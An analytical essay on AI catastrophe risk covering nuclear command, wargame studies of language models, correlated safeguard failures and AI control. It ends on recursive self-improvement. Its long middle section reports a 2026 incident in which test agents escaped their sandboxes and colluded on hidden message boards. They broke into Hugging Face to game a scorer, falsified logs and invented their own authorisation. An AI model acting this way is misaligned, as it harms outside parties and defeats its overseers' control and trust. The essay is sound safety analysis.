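Nuclear forces must always be able to launch on a legitimate order and must never launch without one. Sagan, who studied the NORAD alarms, considered it effectively impossible to guarantee both. Automation often helps with one and makes the other harder. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. This was easier to accept because computers could reportedly restore the wartime targets within 10 seconds. But Russian missiles reportedly return to those targets automatically if they launch without a flight plan, so an accidental launch could still start a war.

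AI would bring similar trade-offs to each part of the system:

| Where AI could enter | What might improve | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensor analysis** | Officers could separate real threats from false ones faster | Officers could believe a wrong alert, or an enemy could feed in false data |
| **Decision support** | Leaders could see an opponent's activity more clearly | Biased reports could produce confident but wrong advice |
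| **Planning and orders** | Orders could reach forces despite damage or jamming | Fewer people would have a chance to stop a mistake |
| **Delivery vehicles** | Uncrewed craft could help a country retaliate after a first strike | Hackers could take over a craft, or its operators could lose control of it |

Warning displays can mislead people even when the sensors work. During the 1983 false alarm, Petrov's screen showed the words "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellites had measured only flashes. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the word "flash" would have been safer because Petrov would have had to interpret the evidence himself, though this would have taken longer.

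A trained system might interpret the flashes more accurately, but it would have no examples of the signs that precede a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed country, because nobody has ever launched one. At best it could flag something as unusual. Even a perfect record of troop and missile movements might not show whether a country planned to strike first, since preparing to do so can look much like preparing to retaliate.

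Greater accuracy can also make officers too trusting of alarms. Suppose the chance of a real surprise attack on any given day is one in ten million, and a warning system detects every real attack but raises a false alarm on one day in ten thousand. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, about 99% of alarms would still be false, but officers would see so few that they might lose the habit of doubting them.

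Long before modern AI, Soviet leaders relied on a KGB computer program called VRYAN to compare American and Soviet strength and warn them when the Soviet Union would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to submit reports that fitted their leaders' belief that the United States was seeking the ability to win with a first strike, and the program's results then reinforced that belief. Horowitz and colleagues think that the leaders, many of them engineers, may have found the program's numbers more credible than other analysis. A language model that summarised the same reports could repeat their bias more persuasively.

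The United States plans to bring AI closer to these decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's strategy for connecting its forces. The strategy relies on AI to organise and analyse information for commanders, and one of its five priorities is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. Commanders would still make the decisions, but AI could affect what they knew at the time.

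### More time or less

AI could process warnings quickly, catch human errors and give leaders more time to think. The same technology could also leave officers with less time to check a conclusion that they trust too much and can't trace. If a computer cuts the analysis of sensor data from five minutes to one, a president gains four minutes to think, unless military planners use that time to launch sooner.

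Automation bias is too much trust in a machine. Horowitz and colleagues describe flight-simulator experiments in which people with very good but imperfect automation missed problems the computer did not flag, and followed the computer when their own training suggested the aircraft was in danger. People can also trust a machine too little, because they lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. An officer who had seen several false alarms might dismiss a correct one.

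Training may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that the military group judged AI more accurately and was less prone to automation bias. But training can also teach people to trust a computer too much, as it did with the Patriot crews in Iraq. The study also points out that some of the risk comes from senior officers' decisions about which systems to adopt, and better judgement by operators would not remove that risk.

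Horowitz and colleagues expect countries to take more risks with automation if they doubt they could retaliate after a first strike. They report that Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, while American officials worry more about false alarms. Improving one country's AI could therefore make another country's nuclear forces more dangerous. A country that feared a first strike of the kind Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe might automate its warnings or launch procedures so it could respond before losing its weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that AI could help an adversary break into the computers that command nuclear forces.

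In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues thought cautious military bureaucracies were unlikely to be early users of machine learning for nuclear operations, and most of their argument concerns older programs that follow written rules. This supports the third view in one respect, because it shows that opaque warnings and excessive trust are dangerous even without advanced AI. Machine learning could make these dangers worse because trained systems are harder to inspect.

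### Perimeter

The Soviet Union found a way to automate part of the decision to retaliate without AI. Its leaders feared that an American strike could kill them and cut their communications before they could respond, and in the 1980s the country developed a system called Perimeter. Former Soviet officers have described how it would work after someone activated it during a crisis:

1. Sensors would look for the light, radiation, ground shock and pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
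2. If they detected an explosion, the system would check for communications with the General Staff, the military high command.
3. If no order to stop arrived within a set period, somewhere between about 15 minutes and an hour, the system would transfer launch authority to duty officers in a bunker.
4. The officers could then fire rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

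Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter was, and some former officials said the Soviet Union never put such a system into service. The National Security Archive notes that only Russian records could settle how it developed.

The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter, so the system seems unlikely to have deterred an American attack. Former officers said that its purpose was to influence Soviet leaders. A leader who receives an uncertain warning may feel pressure to launch before the missiles arrive. If retaliation is certain even after his death, he can wait. Automating the last stage could therefore give people more time at an earlier stage.

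Gaining this benefit meant removing most of the people who might have stopped a mistaken launch. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that so much automation would leave the decision to so few people. If the sensors had mistaken some other explosion for a nuclear one while communications were down, the officers in the bunker would have had nobody to consult. More accurate sensors would make such a mistake less likely, but a government would still have to decide whether a machine should have the power to determine who can launch.

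### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave in invented crises. In the best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models run imaginary countries in wargames. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases an arms race ended with a nuclear attack. The models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly useful as history.

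*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three later models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

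At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for battlefields rather than cities, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in only 17% of games without a deadline, but in every game with one. A safety test without time pressure could therefore have made it look much more restrained than it was.

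All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice without choosing it. Payne's rules gave nuclear-level actions a 5–15% chance of escalating further by accident. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets, and an accident escalated them to all-out war. That war required both the model's choice and the accident, which is the kind of combination the third view predicts.

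The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Real leaders who used nuclear weapons would have to face the deaths, the fallout and the reaction of other countries. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. He also acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

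In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test and collected far more answers. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, changed details such as which country the model was advising, and asked each resulting question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Recommendations to threaten or use them ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

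The difference between under 2% and 95% is smaller than it looks, because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers and Payne counted whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two models choosing each turn, so a typical game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The rest of the difference probably comes from the models, the rules of Payne's game and how each side's escalation provoked the other.

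Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. A commander who asked a model once would not know whether asking again would produce the same advice. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

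The language a model reasons in can affect its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy its opponent without any risk of retaliation. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 93% of English runs but only 17% of Japanese ones. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent designed the game so that launching guaranteed victory, and presented it as a board game because some models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. The launch rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would recommend a real strike, but the difference between languages means an English-only test could miss a large change in behaviour.

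These experiments don't show what a government would do with a model's advice. Payne points out that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. A more relevant experiment would give the same crisis to experienced officers with and without an AI adviser and compare their decisions. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison and recommend studying people and models together. A usually sensible adviser that officers had learned to trust might do more harm than an overly aggressive one that they ignored.

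### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their joint statement was not a treaty and included no inspections. The next month, Biden signed a defence law that made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires human action. The law applies only to the United States, and this provision sets no penalties.

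In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues still counted the United States and China among the seven of the nine nuclear-armed states that had promised human control in some form. The other five were Russia, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. They did not count Israel or North Korea.

These promises rule out a machine that launches on its own, but few governments seem to want one. They put far fewer limits on using AI to analyse warnings, suggest targets and predict what an enemy will do. Perimeter, as the former officers described it, would have complied with the promises, because people in the bunker made the final decision. A president who had three minutes to approve a recommendation that nobody could check would also comply. A stronger agreement would also cover the evidence that leaders receive, for example by requiring them to see sensor readings that no AI system has processed.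 Inspectors would find this difficult to verify, because governments keep their warning systems secret and can change software quickly.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Beyond weapons, the third view covers financial markets, elections and power grids, which can fail without AI but could become more fragile with it. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) explains how this fragility might threaten humanity as a whole. She calls an existential risk decisive if it comes from a sudden, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, and accumulative if many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

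The smaller harms Kasirzadeh has in mind include manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, mass surveillance, discrimination and job losses. Researchers usually treat these as separate from existential risk. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his worries differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on AI ethics, because hers were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks this separation overlooks how the harms interact. For example, false information can weaken trust in government, and a distrusted government will find it harder to manage an economic crisis, which may then reduce trust further. Once several institutions are weak, a fairly small shock can spread from one to the next.

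Suppose, for example, that faked recordings have led two nuclear-armed governments to doubt each other's messages, cyberattacks have made their emergency link unreliable, and software has replaced many of the officers who knew how often warnings are wrong. The countries could survive each of these changes alone. But if together they raised the chance that a false alarm would lead to war from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the chance of at least one war in 50 independent false alarms would rise from about 5% to about 39%. The number of false alarms would be the same, and no single change would have caused the war.

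The main objection is that accumulated harm can be very serious but is seldom existential. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event rather than a combination of bad ones. His definition doesn't settle the matter, because a slow collapse of civilisation would be no better for people than a sudden one. A stronger reason for doubt is that societies have recovered from wars, epidemics and economic collapse, often with help from places that were less badly affected. Slow harm also gives people time to notice and respond, and it would be existential only if every such response around the world failed.

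Kasirzadeh's account suggests the reply that these harms may damage the institutions people need to respond to them. Voters cannot easily correct a government if they no longer know what to believe, and countries that depend on the same few AI models could suffer a common-cause failure and be unable to help one another. This makes a permanent collapse possible, though not likely. Her argument is more convincing as an explanation of how everyday harms could make a decisive event more likely, as in the nuclear example, than as a prediction that they would end civilisation by themselves. It is also hard to test, because she leaves open how to determine when a weakened society could no longer recover.

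## Whether an AI system works against its own safeguards

The faulty chip at NORAD accidentally got past the program that engineers had installed to catch it, whereas an AI agent might look for a way past its safeguards. Engineers usually make dangerous machinery safe by adding safeguards until all of them are very unlikely to fail at once, and that method depends on the machine not looking for ways around them.

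### How several safeguards fail together

If three safeguards fail independently and each misses one failure in 100, all three will miss the same failure only one time in a million.

Real safeguards are seldom independent. They may share a power supply, a sensor or a manager who switches them all off for maintenance. Let p be the chance that one safeguard misses a failure, and let β be the share of those misses whose cause defeats the other two safeguards as well. The chance that all three miss the failure is then

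βp + ((1 − β)p)³

If p is 0.01 and a tenth of the misses share a cause, the first term is one in a thousand and the second is less than one in a million. The safeguards would then all fail together about a thousand times as often as they would if they were independent. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help, because it would shrink only the second term. Reducing the fraction of misses that share a cause from a tenth to a hundredth would lower the total to about one in ten thousand.

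Both calculations assume that failures happen by chance. If an agent could find the rare case in which all three safeguards fail, it could return to that case repeatedly, and the one-in-a-million figure would no longer apply. The risk would depend on how well the agent searched, what it knew about the safeguards and how many attempts it had, so no other fixed figure could replace one in a million. Even an agent that tried things at random would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once in a million attempts. A group of 1,200 agents would need about 830 attempts each for the same chance. Agents that learned from their failures, or read a description of the safeguards, would need fewer.

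The people running an agent can partly control how many attempts it gets. If they stop it the first time any safeguard catches it, a random search gets one real chance, and the odds stay at one in a million. If a blocked attempt only produces an error message, the agent can keep trying.

### Do alignment methods fail independently?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how much AI alignment methods share weaknesses. If ten methods each failed one time in ten and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. If they always failed together, the chance of all ten failing would be one in ten, which is higher than the chance of failure with a single method that fails once in 100.

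Dung and Mai examined seven methods and seven conditions, and used published research to judge which conditions might make which methods fail. Training on human feedback rewards answers that people rate highly, while in training on AI feedback, a model rates the answers by applying written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor teaches a more capable model. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering alters the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. The table gives their verdicts on these five methods.

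| Could this condition defeat the method? | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers will not pay what it costs** | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| **AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Deception appears early in training** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **AI systems collude** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
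| **Training on one narrow task causes misbehaviour in others** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Checking work is not much easier than doing it** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Good behaviour in training does not carry over** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are inexpensive and fit the way companies already build models, but the same five conditions could defeat all three. A company that combined them would have three safeguards with mostly the same weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering would make up for each other's weaknesses much better, since only the last condition clearly threatens both. However, Dung and Mai know of no demonstration of debate in a leading general-purpose model.

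The other two methods have fewer of these weaknesses. "Scientist AI" is a design for a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. In iterated amplification, people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems to solve. Both would reduce performance or increase labour so much that a company racing its competitors would be tempted to do without them.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it cannot supply a value for β. A "yes" in the table means only that there is a real chance of failure under that condition, and nobody knows how likely most of the conditions are. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and limits on access, which work differently from training and may fail at different times.

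In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues studied a model in which they had planted a hidden trigger that made it misbehave whenever certain text appeared in its instructions. Training on human feedback, on examples of good answers, and on deliberately difficult inputs did not remove the trigger, even in combination. A planted trigger differs from an aim that a model acquires by itself, but the experiment shows that several standard methods can fail to remove the same fault.

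Two of the conditions in the table, deception and collusion, are things an AI system would do. A deceptive system could make several safeguards fail at once, much as a flood can disable every backup generator, but here the common cause would be the system itself. Whatever it did to mislead one training method could mislead the others too.

### Can control work without alignment?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a badly behaved system would rarely get far enough to do serious damage. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but call this "a mere engineering problem". Developers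 can inspect the inside of a model, which a fraud investigator cannot do with a suspect, and can use other AI systems to help.

Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences to be where the damage would happen. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer's request from a fraudster's. An email filter can block fraudulent messages without making that distinction, and it would work equally well if a misaligned AI had sent them.

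*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disagrees. It accepts that control is valuable while AI is near human ability, mainly because it buys time to find something better. But it argues that ordinary computer security works only because it can assume a weak adversary. Users know which programs they can trust, such as their spam filter, and attackers spend less than a government could and never entirely escape the law. According to the paper, none of these assumptions would hold against a hostile superintelligence. It compares the problem to espionage, where the CIA protects its computers but also checks whether its own employees are working for Russia.

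The comparison between AI systems and human employees is a good one, but it gives no reason to rely on alignment alone. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed lie-detector tests in 1986 and 1991 while selling secrets to Moscow. Intelligence agencies check their employees' loyalty and also limit what each of them can see, because either precaution may fail.

Narayanan and Kapoor's robot is also an easy case, because its owners can see its mistakes. Early tests would not expose a system that recognised them and behaved well for that reason. Developers would then have to rely on inspecting the model's internal workings. Dung and Mai studied one way of doing this, representation engineering, and think that early deception could defeat it.

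Much of the disagreement is about future systems. The AI Futures Project concedes that control might work indefinitely if AI remained fairly limited, and nobody can yet test a superintelligence. Researchers can, however, test whether today's agents work around their controls, and an incident in July 2026 provided far more evidence about this than any earlier one.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report. It also let three people from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigate. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt,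 2026).

The trouble began in training two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May an agent was working on a spreadsheet task that required online files it couldn't reach. It tried to get onto the internet, failed, and left a file on a shared service that supplied agents with software. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note there asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet.

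In July OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures hacking skill. In each task an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, which proves that it succeeded. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, virtual computers isolated from other systems. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or one another.

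On 8 July, some agents that were stuck on their tasks set up a new message board. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. OpenAI calculated that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

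Researchers can follow what happened because these models write out their reasoning as they work, in text that AI companies call a chain of thought. Statements about what an agent "believed" or "knew" mostly describe this text.

Within hours the agents had a way to produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. Hundreds of them then worked on ways to fool the scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for information on how the scorer worked.

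OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have received full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day its staff connected the agents to the attack.

### The case for a containment fault

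Much of this would have been familiar to Perrow. Agents used the software service both to contact one another and to reach the internet, so it was a single weak point in two separate barriers. Because the agents shared a login, one could read what another had left there.

People also had several chances to intervene. In late May an OpenAI team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test but decided they did not need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the service made it crash. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the crash did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also stresses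 the signs that the company missed. Knight Capital's staff had failed to act on automatic warnings too.

OpenAI protects its commercial products with filters that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that can review risky actions. It also has software that reads many models' chains of thought for signs of trouble. None of these safeguards was running in the July tests. OpenAI had switched off the filters to measure everything the models could do, and had not extended the other protections to all its internal tests. This was therefore a common-cause failure. The safeguards were all missing because OpenAI treated a test as less dangerous than a product, not because of anything the agents did.

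OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the missing safeguards mattered a lot. When the models ran with the standing instructions and software setup of OpenAI's coding product, their tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI also says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

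These results favour Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but they have limits. OpenAI calls the experiments on its product setup preliminary, and it improved its monitors after the incident, when it already knew what to look for. A hundredfold reduction can also leave many agents when a company runs tens of thousands. The same reduction would have left 12 agents on the message board, and a single agent found the Hugging Face passwords that the others used. The monitors also depend on agents writing candidly about their plans. In July the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it.

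### The case for persistent pursuit of an aim

OpenAI closed the agents' first route to the internet on 5 and 6 July, and the agents had found another by 8 July. This is the clearest difference from MCAS and the other older failures, in which the machine did not search for a second route.

OpenAI had started new runs, so the agents of 8 July were not the earlier ones trying again. But OpenAI had been training the research model while the first message board existed, and the model seems to have learned the habit. OpenAI examined one of the model's training runs and found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common as training went on, as did the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication.

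Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI compares such behaviour to that of the racing boat in CoastRunners, although the boat could not act outside its game.

Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The article added that the AI did not know it was hacking, but the chains of thought that OpenAI published a month later contradict this. One agent wrote of the attack, "This is arguably unauthorized", and noted that Hugging Face was an unrelated outside service. By Shah and colleagues' distinction, this was misalignment rather than a mistake, because the agent knowingly went beyond its developer's intentions.

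Another agent stopped because its instructions covered only the test program. A different agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The agent that had stopped wrote that authorisation had arrived and carried on, although no human had given any. A few agents refused, and one wrote of the attack, "clearly unethical. We won't." But Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and were active during it, and more than 90% of them joined in.

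The agents also helped one another in ways that isolated programs would not. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own attempts so that they could learn something useful to the rest. The agent that founded the main board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger computing budget, and the newer agent sent out hundreds of assignments. This meant the project could continue after the agent that started it had run out of time.

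The agents coordinated poorly, however. They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead. This part of the incident fits Hägele and colleagues' prediction that AI will fail erratically. But the disorder did not stop the attack, because only one of the hundreds of agents had to succeed and tell the others.

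### Would an ordinary program have done the harm?

One way to separate the two explanations is to imagine an ordinary program in the same badly isolated sandbox, with the same login and the same impossible task. It would have reported an error, run out of time or repeated the same steps until somebody stopped it.

| What happened | Would an ordinary program have done it? |
|---|---|
| **Heavy traffic crashed the shared service** | Possibly, since a faulty script can also flood a server with requests |
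| **Agents left notes and answered one another** | Only if a programmer had written that function |
| **Agents found a new route after OpenAI closed the first** | Only if someone had supplied both routes in advance |
| **Agents attacked another company to learn about a scorer** | Only if someone had chosen the company as a target |

A criminal could have written a program to do everything in the table. Robert Morris's 1988 worm spread through several security holes that Morris had found and programmed it to exploit. But nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target or wanted it attacked.

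Most of the harm still depended on the safeguards being missing. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the same models would seldom have broken into outside systems under the conditions it sets for customers. So the containment fault explains how the agents got out, but not what they did afterwards. If OpenAI had repaired only the holes the agents used, it would have been relying on them not to find others, even though they had already found others once.

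The test cannot show how lasting or general an agent's aims are. An agent trying only to pass an exam and one trying to control OpenAI would both fail the test, but they would pose very different dangers.

### Power, concealment and gaps in the evidence

The agents collected passwords, administrator rights and access to other computers, the kinds of resources that instrumental convergence predicts a capable agent will seek. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to look for anything that might be useful to the group. But the investigators traced the large projects on the board back to the goal of passing ExploitGym. They found no plan to keep power after the test, and no goal that would have required it.

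Some agents also accepted losing access. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen passwords, one reported to the board that its password no longer worked, and others wrote that they would wait. This is weak evidence that agents will accept being shut down, because most of the important coordinators never faced the choice. Their runs had ended at about the same time early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish.

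The evidence about concealment is more worrying. At least a fifth of the agents whose records the investigators read showed an interest in tampering with those records. In about 7% of the records, an agent had made it look as though it had run a different command. The examples were small trials and easy to spot. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated purpose was to deceive the automatic scorer, and OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers. OpenAI also says none of the tampering it observed affected the records its scorers and monitors use. The investigators found false entries in the records OpenAI gave them, so these may be different sets of records.

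Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave a more alarming personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), writing that, compared with the simple cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. She expects that within six more months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She concedes these agents were "really not trying very hard to be sneaky", but thinks they could easily have tried harder if they had been worried about people instead of the scorer.

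A reader replied that the system may have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information helped it do so. This explanation fits the evidence better than a wish for power does. A falsified record is still a problem for anyone designing safeguards, even if the agent falsified it only to pass a test. But the agent's reason affects what to expect next. An agent that falsifies records only to pass a test has no reason to continue once it has passed, and developers could remove much of its incentive by rewarding it for reporting that a task is impossible. By saying "more than halfway", Cotra treats the remaining steps as similar to those already taken, but they include the one sceptics doubt most, from cheating on a task to working against people for some purpose beyond it.

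The incident may not be isolated. OpenAI researchers told the outside investigators that these models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, and Wijk and colleagues note reports of similar boards made by other companies' agents. The scope the investigators had agreed with OpenAI did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or anything that happened after 13 July. Between then and 19 July, agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a group of research computers. OpenAI says that at least one of their steps was meant to help with an ExploitGym task, but the investigators did not check what happened then.

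OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong objected to the terms, and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates air crashes.

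The investigators had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 records, most of them extremely long, so they used AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The reviewing agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and the reviewing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no instance of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

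## Whether recursive self-improvement removes the limits on other failures

The agents that broke into Hugging Face learned a lot about its systems in a week, but nearly all of them ran on the same two models throughout. Hugging Face could shut them out before anything more capable took their place. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes better AI, might remove this advantage. A fault that engineers now have months to find could pass to several generations of more capable systems before anyone noticed it. Researchers disagree about whether progress could become that fast and what would slow it down.

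The classic argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

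Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the second machine is 20% better than the first, the third is 10% better than the second, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good expected, but none is more than about 46% better than the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give two reasons why gains might shrink like this: good ideas may become harder to find, and some other part of the work may hold up the rest. Whether there is an explosion depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next and how long each generation takes.

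### Loops in reactors and markets

Engineers have long managed self-amplifying processes. In a nuclear reactor, the multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits that each split atom causes. Power falls when k is below 1, stays steady when k is 1 and grows when k is above 1. Operators keep k close to 1 by moving control rods, which absorb the neutrons that split atoms.

The speed of growth also depends on the time between generations. Most neutrons cause the next split within about a ten-thousandth of a second. If all of them did, a k of 1.001 would multiply the power about 22,000 times in one second. But a few neutrons, fewer than one in 100, emerge seconds or even minutes late. While the reaction can't grow without these late neutrons, the same k raises the power by only about 1% a second, which is slow enough for operators and automatic controls to respond. At Chernobyl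 in 1986, k rose high enough for the reaction to grow without the late neutrons. The power surged within seconds, and explosions destroyed the core, which ended the chain reaction.

Trading programs formed a different kind of loop in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. One firm's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. It based its pace on the previous minute's trading volume and ignored the price. Other firms' high-speed programs bought the contracts and resold them, often to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes 27,000 contracts changing hands this way within seconds. This trading raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The SEC, the US market regulator, found that the price fell 5% in five minutes.

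The exchange's computers then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. During such a pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade can go through (IFM, 2011). Buyers returned, and the contract recovered within ten minutes. Hundreds of individual shares and funds collapsed during that recovery before they too rebounded. The SEC later approved five-minute halts for any share whose price moved 10% in five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

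*The Flash Crash*, a study of the trading records, found that high-speed traders did not cause the crash and had traded in the same way on the three previous days. This is compatible with a feedback loop, because programs that follow their usual rules can still speed up a fall they did not start.

In both cases, the process produced nothing that could overcome what stopped it, since extra neutrons cannot disable control rods and extra trades cannot end an exchange's pause. Recursive self-improvement would increase the ability to do research, which is how people get around limits. When chips are scarce, researchers look for algorithms that need fewer of them. When human-written text runs short, they can train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. But research cannot remove every limit. No signal can travel faster than light, and a company that designs a better chip still has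 to wait for a factory to make it.

### A simple model of the loop

Let R be all the research done so far, and let S be the level of the software, meaning how much research it can do on a fixed set of chips. A simple model has two rules:

S = Rʳ

growth of R per month = S

The exponent r measures how much the software improves as research accumulates. The second rule has the software doing all the research, so software that is twice as good works twice as fast. To double S, R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last, but the software does that research at twice the speed. Compared with the previous doubling, the time needed changes by a factor of

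2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table shows the results when the first doubling takes 12 months.

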